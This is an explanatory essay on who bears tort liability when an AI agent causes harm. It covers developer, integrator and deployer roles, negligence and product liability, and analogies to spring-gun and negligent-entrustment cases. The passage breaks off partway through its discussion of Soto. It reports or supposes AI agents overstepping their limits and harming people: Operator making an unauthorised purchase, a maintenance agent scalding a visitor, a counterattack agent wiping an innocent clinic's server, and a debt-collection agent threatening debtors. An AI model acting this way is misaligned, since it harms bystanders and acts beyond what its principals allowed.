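# Who is liable when an AI agent causes harm: lessons from spring guns, negligent entrustment and superseding cause

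## Who stands behind an AI agent, and what an injured person must prove

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps by using tools, with little human supervision. A tool here is anything outside the AI model that the agent can operate, such as a database, a browser, a payment account or a machine. Because agents act as well as answer questions, they can injure people and destroy property while nobody is watching. Tort law, the law of compensation for wrongful injury, governs who pays for the damage. In the United States, tort law is mostly state law that judges have developed case by case, so the answer can differ from state to state. No American court appears yet to have issued a final judgment dividing responsibility for an injury among the companies behind an AI agent, so lawyers argue from older cases about dangerous or unattended things and from early rulings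 on apps and chatbots.

### The chain behind one agent

In an invented case, one company trains a large AI model, and another uses it to build a maintenance assistant for apartment buildings. The assistant reads tenants' complaints, orders parts and adjusts heating equipment. The second company gives it standing instructions to settle complaints quickly and not to wake the staff at night. A landlord buys the assistant and gives it the password to a boiler. One evening a tenant complains that the shower is lukewarm. The assistant turns the boiler far too high, and the water scalds the tenant's sister, who is visiting and has never heard of any of these companies.

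The company that trained the model is the developer. The company that added the tools, instructions and safeguards is the integrator. The landlord, who put the agent to work and gave it access to a real system, is the deployer (or the user, if the deployer is an individual). One firm can fill two of these roles, as OpenAI did when it trained the model behind its Operator agent and built the agent. Operator once bought $31 worth of eggs on its user's credit card, though no instruction warranted the purchase. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, cites this as an example of a model causing injury directly, with no criminal misusing it.

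What each company could have done about the boiler depends on its place in the chain, and for the developer it also depends on how it released the model.

| Party | Can see | Can change | Can switch off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer, model on its own servers | Requests and replies, where it keeps logs | The model and its safeguards, at any time | Any customer's access |
| Developer, weights published | Nothing that happens after the download | Nothing in copies that others hold | Nothing |
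| Integrator | How its product behaves, where it keeps logs | Instructions, tools, limits, approval steps | A tool, or the whole product |
| Deployer | The boiler, the building, the people in it | Which passwords the agent has, what staff must check | The agent's access to the boiler |

Most of the strongest models run on the developer's servers, and customers reach them through a web page or an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send requests and get replies. The developer keeps the weights, the numbers that make up the model. Ramakrishnan explains that such a developer can watch for suspicious use, verify a customer's age or profession before unlocking a capability, update the model and cut a customer off. It can also cut off access to a variant that an integrator has trained through the API. He calls all of these protections "decidedly imperfect" but still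 substantial.

Publishing the weights permanently ends this control. Anyone can download the model, copy it and, with modest technical skill, train its safeguards away. A developer that later finds a flaw can release a better version but cannot fix the copies already downloaded. (Some developers give the weights only to trusted researchers and offer everyone else access through an API.) So if the integrator in the boiler case runs a downloaded model on its own machines, the developer can neither see nor stop what happens that night. The developer may still have been careless earlier, in how it tested the model or in publishing it at all. But this may be harder for the sister to prove, because API logs can show which model a product used and its inputs and outputs, while a downloaded copy may leave no such record. Ramakrishnan worries that this rewards developers for choosing the riskier kind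 of release.

The integrator controls the agent mainly through the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every request, and through its choice of tools. It could have capped the temperature or required a person to approve large changes. The landlord could have withheld the password. Herbosch (2025), in *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms*, regards the developer, meaning whoever makes the agent or the system, as usually the party best able to prevent harm cheaply, since it chooses the training data, the design and the safeguards. He would hold users responsible to the degree that they can understand the risks and make an informed choice, so he would treat a doctor who knows a tool's error rate differently from a passenger in a self-driving car.

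The sister had no choice about whether to use the AI agent. *Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) contrasts a driver who decides to use an autonomous vehicle with a hospital patient who does not know that an AI system is involved in the treatment. The sister is in the patient's position. She read no warning and signed no contract, and her claim has to rest on tort.

### Why the agent is not a defendant

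An injured person cannot sue the agent itself. Under the law, a defendant must be a human being or a body such as a company, and software is neither. The agent also owns nothing it could use to pay damages. Some scholars would grant AI systems legal personhood, but Herbosch thinks that ordinary negligence and product liability, with some adjustments, can handle harm caused by present-day agents.

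A company also cannot easily avoid liability by blaming the agent. In 2025 California legislators barred defendants from using an AI system's autonomy as a defence. Elsewhere defendants can still make that argument, at least in principle. *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* (Farrar, 2026) describes New York City's MyCity chatbot, which told business owners that they could lawfully take a share of their workers' tips, although nobody at City Hall had written that answer. Three Harvard researchers whom Farrar interviewed propose treating such systems as the law treats dogs, with the owner answerable for the animal. The analogy works less well as the chain of agents grows longer. One of the researchers, Jordi Weinstock, points out that an agent may divide a task among thousands of subagents, making it hard for anyone to work out who or what did each part.

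### What negligence requires

Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. According to Ramakrishnan, it is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing law. For each defendant, the injured person must prove duty, breach, cause in fact, proximate cause and damage, usually by showing that each is more likely true than not.

The sister can easily establish duty, because anyone whose conduct creates a risk of physical harm ordinarily owes reasonable care to the people at risk, including strangers. Negligence claims are much harder for people who lose only money, because a duty to avoid causing purely financial loss (or emotional distress) exists only in narrow circumstances. In Ramakrishnan's example, a consumer defrauded by a sales agent that malfunctioned because its developer was careless has no negligence claim. He wants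 judges to widen the duty to cover AI conduct that would be a crime or an intentional tort if a person had done it.

Breach means that the defendant fell short of what a reasonably careful person would have done. Judges sometimes apply a formula named after the American judge Learned Hand, under which a defendant is careless if

B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of the harm without it and L the size of the loss. Suppose a temperature cap would have cost the integrator $500, and that leaving it out created a one-in-a-hundred chance of a $200,000 injury. The expected loss is $2,000, so omitting the cap was careless.

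In practice, a jury will not know the value of P. Herbosch expects victims to struggle to establish it, because the companies hold the information and the expertise. Ramakrishnan is less worried and sees no need to examine the model's inner workings, because courts judge a car maker by its policies, release decisions and accident rates, and they judge human drivers without neuroscience. He would also let a jury infer carelessness from a clear malfunction alone. Negligence law already permits a similar inference for accidents that do not normally happen without carelessness (lawyers call it *res ipsa loquitur*), but extending it to AI models is his proposal and not yet the law.

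A claim against the developer is most likely to run into difficulty over cause in fact. The sister must prove that the harm would not have happened without the developer's carelessness, not only that the model turned up the boiler. If the developer skipped a round of safety tests, she has to show that the tests would have led it to fix the model or hold it back. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, argues that the opacity of AI models will make this difficult and that developers should therefore be liable without proof of carelessness. Ramakrishnan answers that courts already relax this requirement when it would defeat a whole class of deserving plaintiffs. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), Judge Guido Calabresi reasoned that when an act is careless because it raises the chance of a certain kind of accident, and that kind of accident then happens, a jury may infer that the act caused it.

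Herbosch borrows a different remedy from medical malpractice, where some courts award damages for a lost chance. If proper testing would have had a 40% chance of preventing a $200,000 injury, the victim would get $80,000. No court appears to have decided a case about an AI agent using either approach.

Proximate cause limits liability to the kinds of harm that made the conduct risky. Scalding qualifies, because preventing it is why a boiler needs a temperature cap. If steam from the shower instead set off a fire alarm, and a neighbour hurrying downstairs broke an ankle, the missing cap would have helped to cause the fall. But the defendants would have a decent argument that the injury was outside the risk that made their conduct careless. Finally, damage means actual loss. If the tenant had noticed the heat in time and turned off the tap, the companies would have been just as careless, but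 nobody would have had a negligence claim.

### Liability without carelessness

Intentional torts, such as battery, require that the defendant meant to bring about the harmful contact or knew it was substantially certain to follow. A landlord who used the agent to scald a tenant into moving out would commit battery. Most agent accidents involve no such intent.

Strict liability makes someone liable for harm without proof of carelessness. In the textbook example, a blaster whose explosives break a neighbour's wall must pay for it, however careful the work was. Weil and others would extend strict liability to advanced AI. Ramakrishnan objects that a general-purpose model brings large benefits to people who never pay its developer, and that a developer liable for every misuse would withhold useful abilities. His objection is strongest against a broad rule, and he is open to a narrow one for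 egregious malfunctions. Vicarious liability, which makes an employer answer for an employee's wrong, would be another way to hold a company liable when it was not itself careless.

Product liability, which covers harm caused by defective products, is only partly strict. If a product departs from its maker's own design, as with a faulty sensor, it has a manufacturing defect, and the maker is liable however careful it was. A design defect is a flaw in the design itself. Courts commonly test for one by weighing risks against benefits, which comes close to asking whether the maker was careless. A seller can also be liable for failing to warn. Herbosch notes that most harmful AI outputs come from training, so lawyers usually class them as design defects and the strict rule for manufacturing defects seldom applies. He would treat poor training data as a manufacturing defect instead.

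Even the risk-benefit test can help an injured person considerably. Under a standard California jury instruction, the plaintiff has to prove that the defendant made or sold the product, that she was harmed, and that the design was a substantial factor in the harm. The defendant must then prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. In a negligence case, the sister would have the burden of proving carelessness throughout.

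But product liability applies only to businesses that sell or otherwise distribute the product. In the boiler case that could include the integrator and the developer, but is unlikely to include the landlord, who bought the assistant to use it. Product liability would not cover a developer that runs an unreleased model inside its own company, one whose model is stolen, or (almost certainly) one that publishes weights with no commercial motive. Negligence law can apply to all three of these developers.

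### Whether software is a product

All of this assumes that the assistant is a product, which is uncertain in most states. The American Law Institute, whose restatements of the law many judges follow, defines a product as tangible personal property but also includes other items that people distribute and use in a similar way. The lawyers Berbari and Laws point out that statutes in Ohio and Tennessee define products as tangible. Ramakrishnan concludes that no state court has clearly settled whether software is a product or a service, although he also cites a 2025 decision in which the Missouri Court of Appeals treated the Lyft ride-hailing app as a product.

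The Ohio Supreme Court declined to clarify part of this in a case about a 2019 car crash. A driver who was switching between the Uber and Lyft apps on a highway ran into the back of another car. The injured man, Edward Deditch, sued both companies, and Lyft argued that Ohio's product liability statute abolishes claims like his. The federal judge found no controlling precedent and, in Calabrese (2025), *Certification of a Question of Law*, referred the question to the Ohio Supreme Court. That court declined to answer it on 21 January 2026, by four votes to three, according to Bloomberg Law's *Split Ohio High Court Won't Intervene in Uber, Lyft Lawsuit* (2026).

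Trial courts have disagreed about whether apps are products. In 2023 a federal judge handling the national litigation over teenagers' social media addiction examined each function of the apps, instead of each app as a whole, and let product claims proceed. The same year, a California state judge held that social media platforms are not products but allowed negligence claims. Sanchez (2026), in *Are Apps Products?*, describes the trial-level results as inconsistent. Alexander (2026), a lawyer writing from the defence side, also finds no consensus and does not predict whether courts will keep using the function-by-function test.

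The leading ruling on AI is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a 2025 decision by a federal court in Florida in a suit over the death of a teenage chatbot user. The judge refused to dismiss the suit and treated the chatbot as a product. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so an appeals court is unlikely to review that decision. Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* (2026) reports that in October 2026 OpenAI argued in a Florida federal court that ChatGPT cannot be a product, in three suits over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. A California court may answer the question sooner. In *Order Re: Petition for Coordination*, Murphy (2026) brought a group of suits against OpenAI together there as the "ChatGPT Product Liability Cases", though that name does not establish that ChatGPT is a product. The European Union has already settled the question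 with a directive that treats software as a product.

Whether an AI agent counts as a product matters less than the volume of litigation suggests, because an injured person may still win on negligence. SCOCAblog's *The Platform Is the Product* (2026) describes a California case in which the judge would not extend product liability to social media, but the jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in March 2026 for designing addictive features. Courts may also be more willing to treat agents as products than chatbots. Judges who hesitate over chatbots and games tend to worry about imposing liability for words and ideas, whereas an agent can cause harm through an action, such as changing a boiler setting.

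### Three questions from older cases

Whatever the label, a jury in the boiler case would have to compare the conduct of people who were all absent when the water got hot. American courts have done this before in cases involving other devices.

*Katko v. Briney* concerned a spring gun, a firearm rigged to shoot whoever trips it with nobody present. The question there is who set the device. In the boiler case, the obvious candidate is the landlord, who gave an agent control of dangerous equipment and went home. In *Soto v. Bushmaster*, which concerned the sale of a rifle, the question is who supplied the rifle and to whom. The plaintiffs pleaded negligent entrustment, which is liability for supplying something dangerous to a person the supplier knows, or should know, is likely to misuse it. The Connecticut Supreme Court rejected that claim in 2019 and let the case proceed only on the theory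 that the rifle's marketing was wrongful. Both theories bear on the developer and the integrator.

*Benavides v. Tesla*, which arose from a crash in a car with driver-assistance software, concerned how someone's later act affects an earlier party's liability. An example would be the landlord's caretaker getting an overheating alert on the night of the scalding and going back to sleep. A later act like this can be a superseding cause, which relieves an earlier careless party of all liability. More often it leads to comparative fault, where the jury divides the damages among the parties by percentage.

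## Katko v. Briney: liability for a trap that acts when nobody is there

### The farmhouse and the verdict

In 1957 Bertha Briney inherited farmland in southern Iowa, including an 80-acre tract with an old family house on it. Nobody lived in the house afterwards. Over the next ten years intruders broke the windows and took household goods, and the Brineys boarded the house up and posted "no trespass" signs. Bertha's husband, Edward, testified that he had also complained many times to the sheriffs of two counties. On 8 June 1967 someone broke in again.

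Three days later the couple tied a loaded 20-gauge shotgun to an iron bed, pointed it at the bedroom door and ran a wire from the doorknob to the trigger. Edward first aimed at an intruder's stomach, then lowered the barrel towards the legs at Bertha's suggestion. Nobody could see the gun from outside, and the couple put up no warning. According to the court's opinion, reprinted in Open Casebook's *10 Intentional Torts*, Edward said he did it "because I was mad and tired of being tormented", but denied intending to injure anyone.

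On the evening of 16 July, Marvin Katko, a gas station attendant, went with a friend to the house, which he thought was abandoned, to look for old bottles and fruit jars. They had taken some on an earlier visit. They pulled a board off a porch window and climbed in. When Katko opened the bedroom door, the shot destroyed much of his right leg above the ankle. He spent 40 days in hospital, about a year in a cast and another in a brace, and the leg healed shorter than the other.

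Katko pleaded guilty to stealing property worth less than $20 and paid a $50 fine. He then sued the Brineys, and a jury of local residents awarded him $20,000 in compensation and $10,000 in punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant and deter others. His medical bills and lost wages came to less than $3,600, so most of the compensation was for pain and lasting disability.

The Iowa Supreme Court upheld the award in February 1971, with one justice dissenting. Chief Justice Moore stressed that the Brineys' own home was several miles away, so the case did not concern a family's right to defend itself. He approved the trial judge's instructions to the jury, which said that an owner may use reasonable force to protect property, but not force that will kill or cause great bodily injury. A spring gun is justified only against someone who is committing a violent felony or a felony punishable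 by death, or who is endangering human life. Katko had committed a felony by breaking in, but not a violent one.

The decision is weaker authority on punitive damages. The Brineys' lawyers had not challenged them at trial, so the court expressly declined to decide whether a burglar can recover them.

Justice Larson's dissent focused on intent. Both Brineys had testified that they wanted only to frighten intruders, and Edward said he "didn't think" the shot would go through the door "quite that hard." Larson believed the instructions never made clear whether the jury had to reject this testimony before finding the couple liable. He would have held an owner liable for setting a gun with intent to kill or seriously injure, or for installing one carelessly, and he wanted a new trial. He also thought it intolerable for someone hurt while committing a serious crime to collect punitive damages.

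Edward Briney never explained why, if he meant only to scare people, he had used a live shell and aimed it to hit a person already inside the house. Larson conceded that a jury could have inferred an intent to injure from this.

The question matters less now because the Iowa Code's *Spring guns and traps* (2017) makes it a crime to set a spring gun or trap that is meant for a person to trip and can cause serious injury. The prosecutor does not have to show that the owner wanted anyone hurt.

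### Why the owner bears the risk of a mistake

Section 85 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Second) of Torts* (1965) is the usual statement of the rule. An owner who guards property with a device likely to kill or seriously injure escapes liability only if the intruder was in fact someone the owner, if present, could lawfully have stopped with that much force. The Iowa judges quoted the earlier edition, which states essentially the same rule.

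So a householder may use a device to inflict only the force that the householder could lawfully use in person. Where a state's law lets a householder shoot an armed burglar, section 85 would also excuse a householder whose spring gun shot that burglar, unless a statute like Iowa's forbids spring guns altogether.

The words "in fact" put the owner of a device in a worse position than an owner who is present. Bohlen and Burns (1926) explain in *The Privilege to Protect Property by Dangerous Barriers and Mechanical Devices* that a person on the spot can tell a guest from a burglar, shout a warning and choose how much force to use. A spring gun can do none of this and will shoot whoever opens the door. Francis Bohlen went on to lead the drafting of the first Restatement of Torts.

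A householder who reasonably and honestly mistakes a harmless visitor for a violent burglar is not liable for using deadly force, and neither is a hired guard who makes the same mistake. In *State v. Green* (1921), a murder case about a trap in an unoccupied house, the Supreme Court of South Carolina refused to give the owner of a spring gun the same allowance when the visitor looked just as suspicious. A defendant who had been present would have had to show that a reasonable person would have been afraid, and also that he himself was. Bohlen and Burns thought this second requirement gave innocent people real protection, because someone who is there may notice that the visitor is harmless, which a spring gun cannot do.

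| Who opens the door | Owner is present and shoots | Spring gun shoots |
|---|---|---|
| An armed burglar, in an occupied house | Not liable | Not liable, unless a statute bans the gun |
| A thief, in an empty house | Liable | Liable |
| A police officer checking the door, who looks like an armed burglar | Not liable, if the mistake was honest and reasonable | Liable |
| A child looking for a lost ball | Liable | Liable |

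In *Pierce v. Commonwealth*, a 1923 Virginia case, a shopkeeper's spring gun killed a police officer who was trying the shop's door, and the shopkeeper was convicted of murder.

Bohlen and Burns thought there was some argument for leniency when a spring gun protects an occupied house at night, because few innocent people would be trying to get in then, and an accident would resemble a stray bullet fired in lawful self-defence. But they found no decision or judicial remark supporting that distinction.

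The rule was less settled than the Iowa majority suggested. Moore wrote of an overwhelming weight of authority, but in 1926 Bohlen and Burns had counted more decisions allowing spring guns against burglars of unoccupied buildings than forbidding them. They themselves favoured a ban, because calling a break-in a felony does not make it more dangerous to life. Moore cited *Allison v. Fiscus* (1951), in which dynamite that a warehouse owner had buried under the doorway injured a thief. The Ohio Supreme Court recognised the thief's right to damages but left a jury to decide whether the trap was reasonable. Larson relied on the same case in his dissent.

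### Barbed wire and other milder devices

Section 84 of the Restatement covers devices that are neither intended nor likely to cause death or serious injury, such as barbed wire or spikes on a railing. The owner is not liable for injuries to a deliberate intruder if the device was reasonably necessary, its use was reasonable in the circumstances, and either such devices were customary or the owner had taken care to warn likely intruders.

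This is more generous to owners than the rule for guns. An owner may put up a fence that scratches a harmless trespasser, even though an owner who is present may not scratch one who would leave if asked. For this reason Bohlen and Burns doubted the popular maxim that people may never do indirectly what they may not do directly. They defended the exception because the injuries are small, nobody can patrol a whole boundary, and a visible fence keeps most trespassers out without hurting anyone.

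The owner must still build the fence properly. Several courts held owners liable to farmers whose cattle got caught in loose barbed wire near a road, because loose wire added danger without adding protection. A hidden device is also harder to defend because it cannot deter people who don't know about it, which suggests that the owner wanted to hurt people who came in.

### Warning notices in England

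English judges at first gave far more weight to warnings. In *Ilott v. Wilkes* (1820), a man went to gather nuts in a wood where the owner had hidden nine or ten spring guns. He knew about them, but he stepped on a wire and was shot. The Court of King's Bench ruled against him. Justice Holroyd reasoned that a trespasser who knows about the gun and sets it off has in effect fired it himself.

The judges admitted that a landowner could not gain the right to shoot a trespasser he saw merely by announcing that he would. Bohlen and Burns thought this admission undermined the decision, because a sign on a tree is the same announcement made earlier. A trespasser who walks past the sign hopes to avoid the wires and has not agreed to be shot. In *Johnson v. Patterson*, an 1840 Connecticut case about poisoned poultry, the judges described the English practice and rejected it as unsuited to the United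 States.

*Bird v. Holbrook* (1828) concerned a walled garden from which thieves had taken flowers and roots worth £20 or more. The owner set a spring gun with wires stretched among his tulip beds, about fifteen inches off the ground, and posted no notice. The gun shot a young man who had climbed in after a stray peahen, and he won his suit. Chief Justice Best, who had also sat in *Ilott*, treated the missing notice as a sign that the owner meant to injure trespassers and not merely to keep them out. Justice Burrough stated the broader principle that "no man can do indirectly that which he is forbidden to do directly."

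By then *Ilott* had caused a public outcry, and in 1827 Parliament had made it a crime to set a spring gun or similar device with intent to kill or seriously injure a trespasser. The injury in *Bird* came before the Act, so the judges decided the case without it. The Act exempted guns set inside a dwelling house at night to protect it. A gunsmith committed no offence under the Act merely by selling a spring gun. *Soto* is the better case on the separate question of whether a supplier should pay damages.

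Parliament re-enacted the offence in 1861. The *Offences Against The Person Act, 1861*, as published in the Irish Statute Book, covers anyone who sets such a device or causes it to be set, and any occupier who knowingly leaves in place a device set by someone else. The provision is still in use. In a 2008 judgment published by The National Archives, the English Court of Appeal considered whether a contraption was an "engine" within the meaning of the Act. The trial judge had to decide whether it was capable of being an engine, and the jury had to decide whether it was one.

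American courts also decided these cases inconsistently. In *Gray v. Combs* (1832), a spring gun killed an enslaved man who was trying to break into a warehouse. The man who claimed him as property sued, and Kentucky's highest court ruled for the warehouse owner. In the opinion, which Counsel Stack reproduces, the court treated the defence of property as a natural right that the law should not restrain unnecessarily to protect burglars.

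### Posner's objection

Richard Posner, then a law professor and later a federal appeals judge, criticised the strict rule on economic grounds in *Killing or Wounding to Protect a Property Interest* (1971). He thought a flat ban on deadly devices was as crude as blanket permission. He saw *Bird* as a conflict between two lawful activities, growing tulips and keeping peafowl. The wall had not stopped the thieves, and England had little policing in the 1820s, so a spring gun may have been the cheapest effective protection. But spring guns also endanger people chasing stray birds. Posner wanted courts to judge whether a device was reasonable by weighing the property's value, the other ways of protecting it and the danger to innocent people.

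Suppose a gun prevents $500 of theft a year, and each year has a 1-in-10,000 chance of maiming an innocent visitor and a 1-in-100 chance of maiming a thief. If every maiming counts as a $2 million loss, the expected annual loss is $200 for visitors and $20,000 for thieves. The gun therefore seems worth having if injuries to thieves don't count, but it is indefensible if they count the same as anyone else's. The result depends almost entirely on how much weight an injury to a thief should get, which can't be settled by arithmetic. Bohlen and Burns would have rejected the calculation altogether, because they thought society's interest in life and limb differs in kind from its interest in property.

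There is also an economic reply to Posner. Civil liability alone lets owners set a gun as long as they pay for the injuries it causes. Owners know what their goods are worth and who passes by, so they can judge better than a jury whether the gun is worth the damages. This reply is weaker if the owner cannot afford the damages, and it does not apply where setting the gun is a crime.

Posner's argument is strongest when the police cannot help, as is often the case for a company attacked from another country. But attackers commonly work through other people's computers, so a counterattack is much more likely to harm an innocent party than the spring gun in the tulip garden was.

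### Agents that deployers set to strike

Little has been written about how the spring-gun rule applies to AI agents, and no American court appears to have applied it to one. Meyerowitz (2019) discussed *Katko* in *the Spring Shotgun Case, and What it Tells Us About Security Robots*, a column about machines that guard property. The blogger aicounsel asks in *Property v. Property, Deadly Force* whether courts will consider a robot's underlying AI model or its owner's adjustments, but does not suggest an answer. What follows is therefore mostly inference.

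The analogy is closest when a deployer instructs an agent to hurt intruders. If a warehouse owner arms a patrol robot and tells it to shoot anyone who enters at night, section 85 applies almost word for word. The owner has no more right to have a thief shot while asleep than while awake, and a sign on the gate would not change that.

In another invented case, a delivery company tells an agent to watch its network and disable any computer that attacks it. One night, while everyone at the company is asleep, a hacker takes over a dental clinic's server and uses it to break into the network. The agent traces the attack to the server and wipes it, and the clinic loses its appointments and X-rays.

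By analogy with *Katko*, the clinic would ask what the company's staff could lawfully have done by hand. They could not have wiped the server. The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to intentionally damage someone else's computer without authorisation, and it contains no express exception for people who are striking back. So the company had no right that it could pass on to the agent, and it could not defend itself by saying that the agent chose the target. (In California, the 2025 statute on AI autonomy would rule out that defence anyway.)

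The company's mistake about whose computer it was would probably not help either. The company set up the agent to damage the machine at the other end, and it did. An honest mistake about ownership is generally no defence to a claim for intentionally interfering with someone's property. That claim matters to the clinic because negligence law often does not cover purely financial loss.

The analogy has limits even here, because Section 85 is about bodily harm, not damage to a server. If the server had also run a patient monitor and a patient had died, the case would look much more like *Katko*. But the company would have meant to damage a computer, not to hurt anyone, so the patient's family would probably have to prove negligence or recklessness.

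Section 84 might be a useful guide to milder countermeasures. An agent that locks an account after repeated wrong passwords, or blocks traffic from a suspicious address, is more like a fence. It will sometimes shut out a customer who has forgotten a password, but the inconvenience is usually small and people expect it. An agent is more like loose barbed wire if it locks a hospital pharmacist out of the drug records for a whole night when a ten-minute delay would have stopped an attacker, because the deployer has added danger without adding much protection.

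A court would also have to decide whether an agent's reasonable mistake should excuse its deployer, as a human guard's would. Modern agents can do some of what Bohlen and Burns said a device could not. A patrol robot could ask a visitor's name, compare a face with a staff list, recognize that a supposed burglar is wearing a police uniform, give a warning, and call the police instead of using force. The reasons for treating a spring gun more harshly than a guard therefore apply less strongly to such a robot.

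There are still good arguments for leaving the risk with the deployer. In *Green* the defendant needed an honest fear of his own, and it would be odd for a company to rely on a robot's fear. An agent also can't be sent to prison for shooting too readily, as a guard can. The ability to tell people apart helps a deployer only when force would have been lawful against the right person. If a robot correctly identified Katko as a thief in an empty house and shot him, its owner would be as liable as the Brineys were.

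The company that built the agent may also be liable. Bertha Briney was liable along with her husband, and she had helped decide where the gun should point. An integrator that sells a counterattack feature and helps the customer configure it has played a similar part in setting the trap, and could face a claim on that basis. A developer that supplied only a general-purpose model is less directly involved, more like the gun's supplier. If an agent attacks a computer that nobody told it to touch, nobody has set a trap in the sense of *Katko*.

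### When nobody wanted the harm

*Katko* fits most agent accidents badly. The landlord in the boiler case wanted warm showers and did not mean to scald the tenant's sister. Section 85 describes a privilege, a legal justification for harm that would otherwise be wrongful, which owners invoke when they have used force on purpose. The landlord used no such force, so there is nothing to justify. The sister must instead prove carelessness, and a jury would weigh the assistant's usefulness against its dangers, whereas a loaded gun behind a door serves only to hurt or frighten people. She was also a guest, not a trespasser, so the landlord could not argue, as the Brineys did, about how much force an owner may use against an intruder.

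Some deployers fall between the Brineys and the landlord. A lender might tell a debt-collection agent to get the money however it can, even though the agent threatened in tests to have debtors' heating cut off. The lender may not want anyone to freeze, but it knows the danger and chooses to ignore it. In Iowa, wanton and reckless disregard for other people's rights can justify punitive damages even without an intent to injure.

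One part of *Katko* does apply to accidents, which is that the defendant's absence is no excuse. The Brineys set the gun on 11 June and it fired on 16 July, when nobody was there except Katko and his friend. None of the justices thought that the couple's absence helped them. The majority quoted an opinion by Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes of the US Supreme Court, who compared a person who sets a spring gun to one who "had held the gun and fired it". Larson, who was much more sympathetic to the Brineys, would still have allowed a claim for careless installation.

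The landlord's decisions before the tenant complained about the shower correspond to installing the gun. The landlord chose the assistant, gave it the boiler password, set no limits on its temperature range and left nobody on call at night. A jury can find any of these decisions careless even though the landlord was at home in bed when the water overheated. It can judge the integrator's decisions the same way, since the integrator wrote the instruction not to wake the staff.

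A deployer can also be careless by leaving an agent running after learning that it is dangerous. If the landlord had seen in Monday's log that the assistant had heated the water to a dangerous temperature, and had still left the assistant connected on Tuesday, the sister's case would be much stronger. The English Act of 1861 similarly covered an occupier who found a spring gun already in place and knowingly left it there.

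## Soto v. Bushmaster: liability for handing a dangerous thing to someone else

Katko sued only the couple who had set the spring gun, not the businesses that had made and sold it. Suppliers usually have a good defense to a claim like his, because the law does not ordinarily make one person pay for what another decides to do. Negligent entrustment is an exception. It depends on what the supplier knew about the recipient, and the claim can succeed even if the thing supplied has no defect.

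### A borrowed car

The tort goes back to *Dixon v. Bell*, an English case of 1816. A man had sent a young girl to fetch his loaded gun, and the plaintiff's son was accidentally shot. American courts took up the idea in the 1920s, once mass production had put cars on the roads. In the Connecticut Supreme Court's *Soto v. Bushmaster Firearms International, LLC* (2019), Justice Palmer reduced it to three elements:

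1. The defendant entrusted a potentially dangerous thing to someone else.
2. The defendant knew or should have known that this person intended, or was likely, to use it in a way that created an unreasonable risk of physical harm.
3. That use did cause harm, to the recipient or to anyone else.

Suppose a woman lends her car to her brother, knowing that he lost his licence for drink-driving and has started drinking again. He drives home drunk and hits a cyclist, who can sue them both. If he had been sober and the brakes had failed without warning, the third element would be missing, because the accident would have had nothing to do with the reason it was unsafe to lend him the car. If he had hidden the conviction and seemed well, the second would be missing.

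Palmer took the rule from two sections of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*. Section 308 covers letting someone use a thing that is still under the defendant's control, when the defendant "knows or should know" that the person is likely to endanger others. Section 390 covers supplying a chattel (a movable physical object) to someone the supplier "knows or has reason to know" is likely to use it dangerously because of youth, inexperience or some other cause. In the Restatement, a person who "should know" a fact may have to make inquiries, while a person with "reason to know" it only has to draw the obvious conclusion from information already in hand. So a seller under section 390 generally does not have to question buyers.

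The woman who lent the car is liable only for her own carelessness in lending it to her brother. The Tennessee Supreme Court has held that an owner who carelessly lends a car is not vicariously liable for the driver, and so does not owe all the damages merely for lending it.

### Paying for someone else's car

A Vermont jury found Luella Wilson liable for a car crash even though she had only paid for the car. She gave her 18-year-old grandnephew the money to buy it, knowing that he had no licence, had failed the driving test several times and abused alcohol and other drugs. She also told the car salesman that he had no licence and had repeatedly failed the test. A few weeks later, the young man drove off a bridge after drinking and smoking marijuana, seriously injuring his passenger, Mark Vince. Vince sued Wilson, the dealer and the salesman. The trial judge dismissed the claims against the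 dealer and the salesman before the jury could consider them.

In *Vince v. Wilson* (1989), the Vermont Supreme Court rejected the defendants' argument that only someone who owns a thing, or has a right to control it, can entrust it. Courts elsewhere had accepted this argument. An Illinois court had excused a father who sold a car to a son with a known drinking problem, and a Missouri court had excused a garage that returned a repaired car to its visibly drunk owner. The Vermont court relied on a comment to section 390 that extends the rule to sellers, lessors, donors and lenders, and it treated ownership as only one factor. The danger comes from giving the thing to the wrong person, and transferring the title does not reduce it. The court held that the claim against Wilson had properly gone to the jury, and that a jury should also have decided the claims against the dealer and the salesman.

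The Christian Science Monitor's *Vermont Suit Raises Liability Issue* put the loan at $6,300 and Wilson's liability at $950,000, which her insurer refused to pay. David Evans, who chaired an American Bar Association committee, wondered whether banks would now have to check driving records before making car loans. Vince's lawyer replied that the case had nothing to do with lending, since Wilson had gone to the dealership with the boy twice. His reading fits the opinion better. Wilson was liable because of what she knew about one driver, and a bank would not normally know that.

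Even knowledge about a particular person may not be enough for liability. A Vermont trial judge later considered a business that had sold a snowmobile to a woman it knew to be an alcoholic who had recently started drinking again. Nobody alleged that she was drunk when she bought it, and nobody had mentioned plans to drink. The judge thought this fell far short of the knowledge in *Vince*.

### The rifle's route to Sandy Hook

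Remington, the group behind the Bushmaster brand, sold the rifle in *Soto* to the distributor Camfour, which sold it to Riverview, a gun shop in East Windsor, Connecticut. In March 2010 the shop sold it to Nancy Lanza, whose son Adam was 17 and wanted to join the Army Rangers. According to the complaint, she bought it to give to him or share with him. On 14 December 2012 he took it to Sandy Hook Elementary School and killed twenty children and six staff in less than four and a half minutes.

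The estates of nine victims sued Remington, Camfour and Riverview. The federal Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act of 2005 shields gun companies from most lawsuits over crimes committed with their products. It has exceptions for negligent entrustment and for knowing violations of a statute that applies to the sale or marketing of guns. The families argued their case fell within both. There had been no trial, so the judges assumed the families' allegations were true and asked whether those facts would support a legal claim.

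The entrustment claim failed at every sale because nobody alleged that Remington had reason to distrust Camfour, that Camfour had reason to distrust Riverview, or that Riverview had reason to think Nancy Lanza would use the rifle dangerously. The families therefore proposed a looser test, under which a supplier would be liable if it could foresee that the weapon would eventually reach a dangerous user. They said a jury could find this because Remington aimed its marketing at young men who played violent video games and buyers often share guns with their sons.

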